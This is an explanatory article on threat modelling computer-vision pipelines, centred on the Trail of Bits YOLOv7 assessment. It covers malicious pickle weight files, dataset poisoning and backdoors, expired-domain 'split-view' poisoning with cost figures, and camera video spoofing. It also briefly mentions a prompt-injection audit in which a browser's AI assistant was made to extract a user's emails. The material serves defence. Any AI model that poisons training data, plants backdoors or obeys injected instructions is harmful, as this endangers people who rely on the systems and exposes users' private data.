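# Threat modelling of computer vision pipelines: datasets, model files and configuration as attack surfaces

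## What is an object-detection pipeline, and what does a threat model of it describe?

An object detector is a model that takes an image and outputs boxes around the objects in it, each with a class (such as "person" or "truck") and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Engineers use detectors in autonomous navigation, aerial surveillance and industrial quality control. Many choose a model from the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family, which processes the whole image in one pass through a single neural network. An object-detection pipeline is everything used to make and run such a model: the photographs, the labels people draw on them, the training code, the settings, the finished model and the computer that applies it to live video.

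A threat model is a structured description of a system, its possible attackers and the ways they could harm it. For a detector, it covers the usual threats to servers and passwords, as well as threats most web developers never face, such as a stranger editing the training photographs. The security company Trail of Bits published a threat model of YOLOv7, a widely copied version of YOLO, in 2023.

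Suppose a factory camera watches the floor around a press, and a control program stops the machine when an object detector finds a person in the picture. A small team trained the detector on a public dataset, starting from a pretrained model that somebody else had put online and using a configuration file copied from another project. Trail of Bits' *Assessing the security posture of a widely used vision model* describes downloading datasets, model files and configuration files from outside sources as common practice, though it gives no figure for how common.

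### From a photograph to a live detection

Before anyone can download a public dataset, its creators choose a list of classes, collect images, annotate them, discard some and split the rest into one part for training and another for checking the result. Balayn, Kulynych and Gürses (2021) identified these steps in *Exploring Data Pipelines through the Process Lens*, a review of 67 publications on vision datasets. They also identified processing, such as cropping, and augmentation, the addition of altered copies of images to enlarge the set. They found no standard order for the steps, and the publications rarely reported the processing. A team that downloads a public dataset may therefore be unable to retrace how a given photograph came to look as it does.

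The worker's label is stored in a separate text file. Ultralytics' *Object Detection Datasets Overview*, from the company that maintains several popular YOLO versions, specifies one row per object with five numbers: the class, the horizontal and vertical position of the box's centre, its width and its height, the last four as fractions of the image size. If the photograph is 1,280 pixels wide and 720 high, and the worker's box runs from pixel 320 to 480 across and from 180 to 540 down, the row is `0 0.3125 0.5 0.125 0.5`. An image without a label file counts as background, meaning it contains nothing to detect. So if the worker's label file goes missing, training continues with the photograph as an example of an empty factory floor.

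The data manifest defines what the 0 at the start of that row means. The manifest is a short configuration file in YAML, a plain-text format for settings. It lists the folders that hold the training and validation images and names each class number (0 is "person"). It can also contain a web address from which the software downloads the dataset if the images are not on the disk.

Training needs three further inputs. An architecture file, also in YAML, lists the layers of the network. A hyperparameters file holds training settings, such as how large a correction to make after each batch of images. The initial weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and the user can start them from scratch or load them from a pretrained model file, which in YOLOv7 has the extension .pt. *Official YOLOv7* (Wang, Bochkovskiy and Liao, 2023) gives commands for both. The factory team loads a downloaded file.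 *YOLOv7 Threat Model and Code Review* (Crighton, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023), the full report of the Trail of Bits assessment, lists two files that the software writes during training: a checkpoint, from which a paused run can resume, and a cache of the image labels.

The result is another .pt file. An export script converts it into a deployment format such as ONNX, CoreML or TorchScript. The team then copies the exported model to an inference server, a program that receives camera frames and returns boxes. At the factory, this server runs on the plant network, while the team trained the model on a separate office network. YOLOv7 is several generations old, but the current Ultralytics documentation still describes image folders, label files, a YAML manifest and a pretrained .pt file to start from.

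### What a detector outputs, and how engineers score it

For each frame, the network produces many candidate boxes. The software drops those whose confidence falls below a threshold, then handles duplicates, since several boxes may surround the same worker. It measures the overlap between two boxes by their intersection over union (IoU), which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover together. IoU is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap.

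If a predicted box is the same size as the worker's box above, 160 by 360 pixels, but lies 40 pixels too far to the right, the two boxes share 120 × 360 = 43,200 square pixels. Together they cover 57,600 + 57,600 − 43,200 = 72,000 square pixels, so the IoU is 43,200 / 72,000 = 0.6.

Most YOLO versions remove duplicate boxes with non-maximum suppression. As *YOLO26 vs. YOLOv8* (2026) describes it, the software keeps the box with the highest confidence, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a fixed threshold, and repeats. Some newer detectors skip this step. According to *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026), YOLOv10 does so through a training method that yields a single matched box per object. YOLO26, released in early 2026, also omits suppression. These detectors still use a confidence threshold.

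Engineers also use IoU to score a detector against human labels. A predicted box is correct if it has the right class and overlaps a labelled object, one that no other box has already claimed, by at least a chosen IoU. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Suppose the factory team tests its detector on images that contain four people, and gets five boxes:

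| Box | Confidence | IoU with a real person | Correct at IoU 0.5? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.88 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.81 | 0.79 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.60 | yes | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| D | 0.20 | 0 (a coat on a hook) | no | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| E | 0.15 | 0.70 | yes | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Average precision condenses such a table into one number. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) gives the usual definition, which is the area under the precision-recall curve obtained by ranking the boxes by confidence. One common method takes the highest precision available at or above each of eleven recall levels (0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1) and averages the results. Here that precision is 1.00 for the eight levels up to 0.7 and 0.80 for the other three, so the average precision is (8 × 1.00 + 3 × 0.80)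 / 11, or about 0.95.

Mean average precision, or mAP, is the mean of this figure over all classes. For mAP50, a box needs an IoU of at least 0.5 to count. The stricter mAP50-95 averages the results at ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so loosely drawn boxes lower it. Box C, for example, would stop counting at the 0.65 threshold. *Official YOLOv7* lists an mAP50 of 69.7% and an mAP50-95 of 51.2% on COCO, a public dataset of everyday objects in 80 classes.

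An average precision of 0.95 looks reassuring, and for the press it may be badly misleading. If the control program ignores boxes below a confidence of 0.25, it never acts on box E, and one person in four goes unnoticed. Lowering the threshold to 0.10 recovers that person, at the price of stopping the machine for a coat. Real detectors show the same trade. In an example from Ultralytics' *Reading Detection Metrics Honestly*, the class "person" has a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.54 at a threshold of 0.25, against 0.63 and 0.80 at a threshold of 0.10. (The example uses only four images, so the figures illustrate the trade and measure nothing much.)

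The mAP is calculated from the whole ranked list of boxes, whereas a machine runs at one confidence threshold. The example commands in *Official YOLOv7* use a threshold of 0.001 to evaluate the model, 0.25 to run detection and 0.35 to export to ONNX. Anyone who can edit the machine's threshold can change how many people the press stops for without changing the model or its published mAP.

### The terms of a threat model

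According to Tufts University's *Overview of Threat Modeling*, a threat model typically contains a description of the system, the assumptions behind it, the possible threats, an action against each threat, and a way to check the work. The overview organises threat modelling around four questions from Adam Shostack's book on the subject: what are we working on, what can go wrong, what are we going to do about it, and did we do a good job?

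Teams usually answer the opening question with a data flow diagram, which shows the system's components and the data that passes between them. The factory's diagram would show the website that hosts the dataset, the training computer, the inference server, the camera and the press, with arrows for the files and video frames sent between them. The team then groups the components into trust zones, which here are the public internet, the training network and the plant network. A trust boundary is the line between two zones, where security checks control, or should control, what passes. Data that crosses one may need to be validated before use, as Tufts University advises, or blocked entirely. The factory's dataset, pretrained model and configuration file all cross the boundary between the internet and the training network, and the exported model crosses another on its way to the plant.

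The attack surface is the set of points where an attacker can put something into a system or change something in it. The official US definition, in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) entry *attack surface*, also includes points where an attacker can take data out. The factory's attack surface includes the hosts of all three downloads, the connections that carry them, the disk that stores them, the inference server, and the floor in front of the camera, since anyone who walks across it supplies input to the model.

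A threat scenario ties these pieces together. "Somebody might tamper with the model" is too vague to act on. "An intruder takes over the site that hosts the pretrained model and swaps the file, and the team loads the replacement" gives an actor, a precondition, an action and a point where a check could go. It still lacks a consequence, and for that security engineers usually refer to three aims, which NIST's *information security* entry defines:

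- Integrity means guarding against improper changes to information. A press that keeps running because someone has altered the detector to miss people is an integrity failure.
- Availability means timely and reliable access to the system. An attacker breaks it by crashing the inference server. If the control program lets the press run when no boxes arrive, the crash endangers people; if it stops the press by default, the crash costs production.
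- Confidentiality means keeping information from those with no right to it. At the factory that covers the video of the workers and perhaps the model itself.

### Why machine learning adds attack points

An attacker can get into an object-detection pipeline by the same routes as any other computer system, such as stolen passwords, unpatched servers and malicious software libraries. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST catalogue of attacks (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), many AI systems face both these attacks and others that exploit the way models depend on data.

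In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules and a reviewer can read them. The factory's detector learned its rule for what a person looks like from thousands of labelled photographs, and training stored that rule in the model's weights, where a reviewer can't read it. Anyone who changes the photographs or labels can therefore change the detector's behaviour without changing any code. Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers by what they control: some of the training data, its labels, the model's parameters, the source code of the learning algorithm, the inputs to the finished model, or only the ability to query it. An attacker who controls training data can poison it to degrade or redirect the model, or to plant a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the picture. Control of the inputs alone can be enough to mislead a detector. They cite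 known cases in which altered images led vision systems to misread stop signs as speed limit signs.

Incorrect class names in a dataset manifest can cause harm. Ultralytics' *Write a Dataset YAML* warns about a manifest in which "person" and "forklift" are swapped. The software checks that each class number is within range, but it cannot check what the number stands for. Training succeeds, the validation score looks fine, and every prediction has the wrong name. At the factory, the press would stop for forklifts but keep running when it should stop for people. The warning concerns an honest mistake, but an attacker with write access to the file could make the same change on purpose.

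Some of these files can also contain code. A .pt file may use pickle, a Python storage format that can include instructions that run when the file is loaded. Crighton and colleagues found that YOLOv7 loaded such files throughout its code, and that it also executed text from its architecture file as Python. An engineer who downloads weights or settings may therefore be running a stranger's program on the training computer without realising it. A malicious pickle file can run its code and still load a sound model, so the team's accuracy test would not detect the attack. Scanning the file for hidden code would not reveal weights trained to overlook people, so the factory team has to check each download separately for malicious code and for tampered weights.

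## How is a lightweight threat model of an object detector built?

Two consultants built the YOLOv7 threat model in four working days, from 30 May to 2 June 2023, which Crighton and colleagues count as two engineer-weeks of effort. They worked from the academic papers on YOLO, the YOLOv7 code and the user documentation. They had no help from the YOLOv7 maintainers, who did not answer an invitation to take part that Trail of Bits sent six days before the work began.

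The threat model fills nine pages and contains a list of data types, a diagram, and tables of components, connections, actors and threat scenarios. It is lightweight, meaning that the exercise is short and stops at threat scenarios and summary recommendations, without investigating each scenario far enough to confirm a finding. It was meant to direct a second pair of consultants to the parts of the code that most needed a close reading.

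### The two methods behind the exercise

Crighton and colleagues credit two earlier methods. One is Mozilla's *Rapid Risk Assessment*, a meeting of about half an hour, usually between a risk analyst and somebody responsible for the service. The analyst spends one minute on names, five on what the service does, five to ten on its data, five to ten on threat scenarios and five on recommendations. A first meeting that runs past 60 minutes counts as a failure.

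The data part of the meeting produces a data dictionary, which lists every kind of data that the service stores, processes or can access, and gives each a confidentiality class. For the scenarios, the analyst asks what would happen if all of that data leaked, was wrong or disappeared. To save time, the analyst doesn't record types of attacker and cuts short any discussion of how likely an attack is or how well existing protections work.

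The YOLOv7 consultants followed Mozilla in listing the data first and settling for a high-level analysis. They did not hold the half-hour meeting, which would hardly have been possible without a maintainer to question. They also added a list of attackers, which Mozilla leaves out.

The other method is a draft from NIST. Souppaya and Scarfone (2016), in *Guide to Data-Centric System Threat Modeling*, describe a form of risk assessment that models attack and defence for selected data within a system. NIST published the draft in March 2016 and said in January 2025 that it still planned to finalise it. Aouad (2023), in *NIST’s Threat Modeling Recommendation and Methodology*, lists its four steps. Here they are for the factory from the previous section, with the exported model file as the chosen data:

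1. Identify and characterise the system and the data. The team writes down where the model file may be stored, how it moves between networks, whether its integrity, availability or confidentiality matters most, and which people and programs can reach it.
2. Identify and select the attack vectors to include. One would be an intruder on the office network who overwrites the file before an engineer copies it to the plant.
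3. Characterise the security controls that would mitigate each vector.
4. Analyse the whole model, including what each control costs in money, speed and convenience.

A drawback of starting from chosen data, as Aouad points out, is that the failure of a system that doesn't hold that data falls outside the scope. For example, a factory team that chose its training photographs would never consider what happens when the inference server crashes.

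The YOLOv7 exercise covers the first two steps at length. It records existing controls mainly in one table column, which lists the authentication on each connection, and it does not compare the costs of possible controls.

### Data types, diagram and components

The list of data types gives no confidentiality classes, so it is closer to an inventory of formats than to Mozilla's dictionary. It includes YAML settings, .pt weights, text files, shell scripts, JSON, ZIP archives, nine image formats and eight video formats. It also includes the network protocols that deliver these inputs, such as RTSP, which many cameras use to stream video.

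The formats matter because each one needs software to read it, and a flaw in that software gives an attacker a way in. One of the later threat scenarios is a malformed image or video that exploits such a flaw.

The outputs on the list are all export formats for the finished model, such as ONNX, and don't include the boxes and confidence scores that the model produces. That may be reasonable for a review of YOLOv7's code, but it is a gap for the factory, which uses those boxes and scores to stop the press.

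The data flow diagram shows one scenario, in which a team trains a YOLO model on an external dataset and deploys it to an inference server that receives new images from the public internet. Dotted outlines mark the zones, and red bubbles mark each attacker's position. Trail of Bits says that the diagram and the threat model don't describe any particular application or deployment.

The consultants list 23 entries in their component table and draw some careful distinctions, such as the one between static and dynamic data sources. A static source, such as COCO, is assembled once and re-hosted with little change. A dynamic source is either assembled by a program from many sites, as when the tool img2dataset gathers a dataset from web addresses, or captured live, as with a webcam feed. An attacker has to alter a static source where it is hosted or in transit, whereas a dynamic source can change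 whenever any of its sites gets a new owner.

The table also marks third-party software libraries and other programs running on the same computer as out of scope. The consultants considered what a hijacked library could do to YOLOv7, but not how someone would hijack the library. Without a limit like this, the four-day exercise would have had to cover the security of every package YOLOv7 installs.

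### Drawing the zones

Trail of Bits described its general procedure, TRAIL (Threat and Risk Analysis Informed Lifecycle), in *Threat modeling the TRAIL of Bits way* in February 2025. The YOLOv7 report doesn't use that name, but its method draws on the same Mozilla and NIST documents, so the 2025 account is probably a fair guide to how the consultants worked in 2023.

TRAIL analysts first draw the trust boundaries, then group the components that share them into zones. They also draw boundaries where security controls should exist but don't. This matters a lot for YOLOv7 because it does little to verify the files it downloads. An analyst who drew boundaries only around existing checks would find hardly any boundary between the internet and the training computer, and would therefore miss the most obvious place to add one.

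Shostack (2026), in *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries (Threat Model Thursday)*, reports that some learners got stuck on the meaning of "trust", so the new edition of his threat-modelling book uses "boundary" instead of "trust boundary". He adds that people use "boundary" for a location, for the policy that should hold there, and for the technical system that enforces it. These can differ at the factory, where the policy may be that only tested models reach the plant network, while enforcement depends on an engineer who carries model files in on a USB stick.

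Four of the YOLOv7 components serve as zones: the internet, the training network, the deployment network and the YOLO training system. Other systems need fewer. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) divides Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI assistant, into two main zones: the user's computer and the servers of Perplexity, the browser's maker. These were enough to show that the assistant's tools carried data between the two. The auditors then demonstrated attacks that used the assistant to extract a user's emails.

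### The connections between zones

The next table in the YOLOv7 report lists what passes between zones. In shortened form, its eight rows are:

| From | To | What moves | Authentication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | Internet | Images scraped from many sites into one dataset | None |
| Internet | Model network | Datasets | None |
| Internet | Model network, YOLO system | Third-party software libraries | None |
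| Internet | YOLO system | Configuration files | None |
| Model network | YOLO system | Configuration files already on a local disk or a nearby computer | File permissions |
| Model network | Model network | Training results, which monitoring tools such as TensorBoard read | File permissions |
| Model network | YOLO system | Environment variables (settings that a program inherits when it starts) | Local user account |
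| YOLO system | Model network | The trained model, which the team deploys to a host | — |

The original also gives connection types, such as HTTP or HTTPS for scraped images and the local file system for stored configuration files.

No row that starts on the internet has any authentication. HTTPS fills only part of this gap. It protects a file in transit and lets the computer check which site it has reached, but an intruder who controls that site can still send an altered file over a valid HTTPS connection.

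One weakness of the table is that it refers to a "model network", which isn't among the components. In most rows this evidently means the training network, but in the last row it may mean the network where the model is deployed, which the factory keeps separate from the training network.

There is also no separate row for downloading pretrained weights, although the component table lists the initial weights file. Trail of Bits' summary of the work uses "configuration files" loosely enough to include pretrained files, so the fourth row may cover them. More seriously, no row covers live images sent to the inference server, even though the diagram shows them.

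### From a connection to a scenario

The consultants defined six threat actors by what each can reach:

- An *end user* can submit live data to the deployed model.
- *Data upstream* is the source of the images or video.
- *Dependency upstream* is the source of the software libraries.
- A *network insider* has access to at least one computer on the model network.
- A *local attacker* has access to the computer that holds the model.
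- A *malicious contributor* controls some or all of YOLOv7's source code.

Crighton and colleagues include among the actors anyone whom an attacker could induce to take part or whom an attack could affect, even if they are not hostile. For example, a university that hosts a dataset on a badly maintained server is "data upstream" and may be the first victim.

TRAIL pairs each connection with the actors who could exploit it. Each pair is a threat actor path. Trail of Bits says this keeps the analysts rigorous while the rest of their discussion with a client stays fairly free-form. The YOLOv7 report doesn't list its paths, but one is easy to reconstruct from the dataset download in the second row of the table.

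The dataset files are downloaded from a website to a disk that the training computer can read, and nothing authenticates them. Of the six actors, data upstream supplies the files, so whoever controls it can change them. The end user only sends images to the finished model. A network insider could alter the files after they arrive, but the report treats tampering with local storage as a separate scenario. The path is therefore "data upstream, through the dataset download". In the report's scenario, an attacker gains control of the server that hosts the dataset, or intercepts the connection, and serves a modified version.

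The same row yields another scenario when the connection uses plain HTTP, because an attacker along the route can alter the data without compromising the server. The row above it, on scraped images, yields a third scenario, in which a domain that img2dataset downloads pictures from expires and an attacker who acquires it can poison a small part of the dataset.

### The scenarios

The full table sorts the scenarios by what the attacker compromises: the dataset, the host computer or the running YOLO process.

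| Group | What the attacker does | Actor |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Takes over a dataset's server, or intercepts the download, and serves an altered copy | Data upstream |
| Dataset | Tampers with a downloaded model or the team's own labelled data in local storage | Network insider |
| Dataset | Gains an expired domain that a scraping tool still visits | Data upstream |
| Dataset | Puts code into a library that prepares images for training | Dependency upstream or local attacker |
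| Dataset | Alters training data during an unencrypted HTTP download | Data upstream |
| Dataset | Poisons the dataset at its source, so that the local copy has wrong labels | Data upstream |
| Host | Takes over a minor program on the model's computer | Network insider or external attacker |
| Host | Sets environment variables that PyTorch, the library YOLOv7 runs on, reads at start-up | Local attacker |
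| Host | Gets code into YOLOv7 or a library and gains control of the machine | Malicious contributor or dependency upstream |
| Process | Exploits a flaw in YOLOv7, for example through code in a configuration file | Local attacker |
| Process | Uses a monitoring tool to overwrite intermediate training files and corrupt the weights | Local attacker |
| Process | Gets code into YOLOv7 or a library and spoils the model's predictions | Malicious contributor or dependency upstream |
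| Process | Supplies a malformed image or video that exploits a flaw in the software reading it | Data upstream |

The scenarios total thirteen (six, three and four), but Trail of Bits counts twelve in its summary and does not explain the difference. Overlapping rows might account for it, though this is a guess. The first dataset scenario already includes interception, which the fifth describes again for HTTP. Malicious code in YOLOv7 or a library appears under "host" when the aim is to control the machine and under "process" when the aim is to spoil predictions. Counting either pair as one would give twelve.

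The consultants listed an end user who can send images to a deployed model, but this actor doesn't appear in the table. This follows from the missing row, because without a connection for live images there is nothing to pair the end user with. One scenario also names an "external attacker" who isn't among the six listed actors. No scenario aims to steal the model or the images it processes.

The thirteen scenarios include very little about the camera, so they would make a poor checklist for a team securing a working one. This is less of a problem for the original exercise, which was meant to guide a code review, and that review did examine how the inference server handles incoming data.

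### The factory camera, worked through

In the previous section, the camera stayed on the plant network with the inference server. *Continuous TRAIL*, Trail of Bits' guide to keeping a threat model up to date, places a new component in an existing zone if an actor who gains access to another component there would implicitly gain access to the new one.

Suppose the server stands in a locked cabinet and the camera hangs from a beam above the press. An intruder who takes over the server can read the video but cannot turn the camera. A cleaner with a ladder can turn it without access to the server. The camera fails the test, so it goes into a new zone, the factory floor.

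The new zone needs its own entry in the connections table. Video frames travel from the factory floor to the plant network over RTSP. Suppose the server logs in to the camera with a password, but has no means of checking that the frames really come from that camera. (Crighton and colleagues recommend that YOLOv7 support the encrypted version of the protocol.) The actors on this path include anybody with a computer on the plant network, such as a maintenance contractor. The scenario can then be written out in full:

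*A contractor's laptop on the plant network takes the camera's place and sends recorded video of an empty floor. The server accepts it, the detector finds nobody, and the press keeps running while a worker stands beside it.*

This scenario includes a consequence, which most of the YOLOv7 scenarios lack, because the team knows what its detector is for. It also suggests that a check could go where the server accepts the stream.

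A second path needs no network access. Somebody bumps the camera or deliberately turns it, so that it films a wall. The detector still works, and it correctly reports no people. In the factory, the person who moved the camera has the role of an end user, as does everyone who walks through the picture, because they all supply live data to the model. That data enters through the lens, so a password can't protect it.

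The last new entry is the message from the inference server to the control program indicating whether a person is near the press. Anyone who can forge that message doesn't need to tamper with the camera, the model or the dataset.

The team will need to update the table as the factory changes. If a manager asks to watch the video from home, the team has to record the new connection from the internet to the plant network and work out who could use it. Trail of Bits advises its clients to keep at least four things current while a system is still developing: the zones, the actors, the connections between zones, and the assumptions that matter for security. It doesn't recommend tracking every connection between individual components at that stage, and a small team that tried to might stop maintaining the model.

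### When the work goes further

In a comprehensive threat model, analysts go on to turn the scenarios into findings by investigating whether an attack would work, judging how severe and how difficult it is, and recommending specific remedies.

The firm's 2022 assessment of Linkerd, software that manages traffic between services in a computing cluster, includes an example of this step. One scenario was that an insider confined to one part of the cluster could read operating data about the rest. Further research showed that Linkerd's web dashboard had no access controls, so an attacker who found its address with a scanning tool could learn in detail what was running on the cluster.

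The contractor scenario for the factory is plausible but untested. It would become a finding once somebody connected a laptop to the plant network and checked whether the server accepts its video.

Clients often use a lightweight threat model to decide where to look next, and Trail of Bits did the same with YOLOv7. A different pair of consultants reviewed the code from 7 to 16 June 2023. They manually examined the functions that read configuration files and download datasets, which they chose based on the threat scenarios. They did not have time to check in detail whether each model component matched its published design.

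TRAIL also relies on long conversations with the people who build the system to bring out unwritten assumptions. The YOLOv7 consultants had only documents and code. Someone who ran a detector on a press, for example, could have told them within minutes that missing a person is worse than raising a false alarm.

### What a deployed vehicle adds

Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, model a vision system that is already on the road, although they also include its design and training. They sort what needs protection into five classes of asset. Set against the YOLOv7 artefacts, these show where the earlier model is thin:

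| Asset class | Examples in the vehicle | Treatment in the YOLOv7 model |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Camera images, laser and radar measurements, received messages | File formats and protocols listed; no connection for live images |
| Data | Training, testing, calibration and operational data | Six scenarios |
| Models | Architecture, weights, configuration, inference logic | Separate components for each file |
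| Outputs | Labels, positions, velocities, confidence scores | Exported models only |
| Interfaces | Links to sensors, storage, software, and actuators such as the brakes | Mostly downloads and local files |

They define attackers by access, as Crighton and colleagues do, but use three broad levels instead of six roles. Physical access lets an attacker change objects around the vehicle or interfere with its sensors. Remote access lets an attacker tamper with signals and messages. Privileged access lets an attacker modify stored data, model parameters, software or settings. The YOLOv7 actors mostly have some control over files or computers, and none is a roadside attacker using a sticker.

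To find where attacks could happen, Gupta and Passerone use sixteen attack points from research on biometric recognition, the technology behind fingerprint and face readers. They classify thirteen as applying only while the system is running, two only during training and testing, and one to both. The thirteen include replaying an old signal, modifying a score and overriding the final decision. At the factory, an attacker could do the same by replaying recorded video, changing the confidence of a box or overriding the message to the press.

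The borrowed list fits imperfectly in places. Two of its sixteen entries, "false match" and "false non-match", are results of an attack, not places where an attacker can intervene. Gupta and Passerone acknowledge that biometric and automotive systems are not identical. The list works well enough as a systematic starting point, which is how they say they use it.

They derive three attack surfaces (data, models and inputs) from the sixteen points and describe eight kinds of attack on them. Five of the eight directly threaten confidentiality, for example by copying a model through repeated queries or revealing whether a particular image was in the training set. Factory video shows identifiable workers, so a team working with it would want at least one scenario involving an attack on confidentiality.

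Gupta and Passerone conclude that inputs are the most exposed surface in practice. An attacker can mislead a camera with just a printed patch and a line of sight. Interfering with a laser sensor requires a calibrated laser, and most attacks on data and models require some access to the pipeline. They base this ranking on a survey of published attacks and on reasoning about effort, and they give no count of real incidents. Still, the YOLOv7 table omits the connection they rank highest.

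Vehicles also combine several sensors, and how they do so changes the attack surface. If the software merges camera and laser data early, a disturbance in one can spread into the combined data before anything has checked it. If the software first makes a separate decision from each sensor's data, it can compare the decisions more easily, but it may lose some of the benefit of analysing all the data together. The factory could add a light barrier in front of the press that stops the machine regardless of the detector's output, so an attacker would have to defeat both the detector and the barrier.

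The two threat models differ on how much access an attacker needs to poison training data. Gupta and Passerone place data poisoning among the attacks that generally require privileged access to a data or model pipeline, or long physical proximity to the hardware. In the YOLOv7 scenario with the expired domain, the attacker has neither, but controls the lapsed web address from which the victim's own software fetches the altered pictures. Gupta and Passerone's view is reasonable for a detector trained entirely on a company's private recordings. The factory team trained on a public dataset, so the YOLOv7 scenario fits their case better.

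## How could an attacker get altered data into a training set?

Before training starts, people collect and label the photographs that the factory's detector will learn from, a website hosts them, a network carries them, a disk stores them, and a software library resizes them. An attacker who controls any one of these steps can change what the detector learns, often without accessing the factory's own computers.

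| Route | Actor | Boundary crossed | Access needed | What the attacker can alter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised dataset host | Data upstream | Internet to training network | Control of the server with the files | Images and labels |
| Interception of an unencrypted download | Somebody on the network path | Internet to training network | A position between the team and the host | Images and labels |
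| Expired web domain | Data upstream (the domain's new owner) | Internet to training network | The price of the domain | Images only |
| Edit timed for a snapshot | Any contributor to a site that the public can edit | Internet to internet, then to the training network | An ordinary editing account | Whatever contributors can edit |
| Tampering with local storage | Network insider | File permissions inside the training network | Write access to the disk | Images and labels |
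| Preprocessing library | Dependency upstream or local attacker | Internet to training network, as software | Control of a release, or of the installed copy | Images, and any labels the library handles |
| Labelling supplier | The supplier's staff, or an intruder in its systems | Supplier's network to training network | A labelling account | Labels |

The six dataset scenarios in the YOLOv7 threat model cover five of these routes. None of the six is specific to timed edits or labelling suppliers. The closest is the general scenario in which an attacker poisons a dataset at its source.

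### A dataset that arrives as one file

YOLOv7's documentation links to the COCO images as three ZIP files, for training, validation and testing. An attacker who took over the server behind those links could give altered images to everybody who downloaded the files afterwards, but not to teams that already had a copy.

In the version that Crighton and colleagues reviewed, all three links used plain HTTP, so an attacker on the engineer's network could replace the images in transit. The consultants recommended HTTPS links and rated the flaw as low in severity and difficult to exploit.

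YOLOv7 can run detection on YouTube videos, and it identifies YouTube URLs by looking for "youtube.com/" or "youtu.be/" anywhere in the text. A URL on another website therefore passes the check if it contains either string after the domain. The fix is to check only the domain and to watch for deceptive subdomains. The attacker still has to persuade an engineer to use the link. The tainted video then makes a sound model perform badly.

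Crighton and colleagues rated this finding low too, because the video goes only to a model that has already been trained. They add that the same flaw would be more severe during training, when an attacker could use it to plant a backdoor or degrade the model. By that reasoning, the HTTP links arguably deserved a higher rating, because they affect training data.

### A dataset that arrives as a list of links

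Some image collections are too large to host cheaply, or contain images that the maintainers have no right to redistribute, so the maintainers instead publish a list of the images' web addresses with their captions or labels. Each user then downloads the images with a tool such as img2dataset.

DataComp CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs from the web, works this way. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) reports 2.2 million downloads of CommonPool and smaller related datasets.

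If the owner of a domain name stops paying the registration fee, anyone can register the name and decide what every old link to it returns. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's maintainer and a later user see different images at the same address. They assumed the attacker had little money or skill and could not change captions or add links.

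Researchers examined ten datasets. In May and August 2022, they looked up every image-hosting domain from two data centres and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups found no record. They counted an expired domain as buyable if at least one registrar offered it for sale. They then ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar and calculated that, in 2022, $1,000 would have bought domains hosting between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset.

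The table below gives their updated figures, at 2023 prices. The shares in the fifth column are minimums, and the last column converts them into numbers of images.

| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Images, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% | 4,400 |
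| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% | 14,000 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% | 200,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% | 750,000 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% | 250,000 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% | 450,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% | 230,000 |

An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, by spending $60 a year on expired domains that had hosted them. Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but new ones can have them too. On the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of it for $1,000, because some domains had lapsed during the nearly one year its makers spent collecting images.

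Buying an expired domain only lets an attacker poison a dataset if people download the dataset afterwards. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests. They counted a download only if one IP address requested at least 90% of the images they controlled for that dataset, and at least half of its requests to their domains were for those images. By this strict test, they saw more than 800 downloads in six months that they could have poisoned. They answered every image request with a "not found" error, so they poisoned none of the downloads.

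These datasets pair images with names or captions, so the percentages don't apply to a detector trained on the COCO files. The method would work on any detection dataset that consists of links. A buyer can't edit the labels but can make them wrong by changing the images. For example, if a label puts a person left of centre, the buyer can serve a photograph with a bare wall in that spot.

COCO is a fixed file on one host, which is probably hard to break into, but an attacker who managed it would control the whole dataset. LAION-400M is a list of links to images on about 5.6 million domains. Each domain gives an attacker control of only a small part of the data, but some are for sale, and the attacker can change the images years after the maintainers checked them.

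A fixed file also lets two teams check that they have the same data, which users of a dataset distributed as links often can't do, even when nobody has attacked it. Of the 3.3 million images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those were identical to the 2018 files. Website owners often resize and re-encode pictures, so a malicious replacement is easy to miss among the harmless changes.

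Dataset builders mostly treat unreliable links as a nuisance. *Theia* (2026) describes a downloader for Incidents1M, a vision dataset published as links, that handles dead links and error pages served as images. It discards incomplete files and draws replacements from the remaining links. This check would not stop an attacker's photograph, which would be a complete file. *TECCI* (2026), a small set of images for testing picture editing, avoids links. One person took all the photographs, and anyone can download and keep the files.

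### Newer measurements and changes by maintainers

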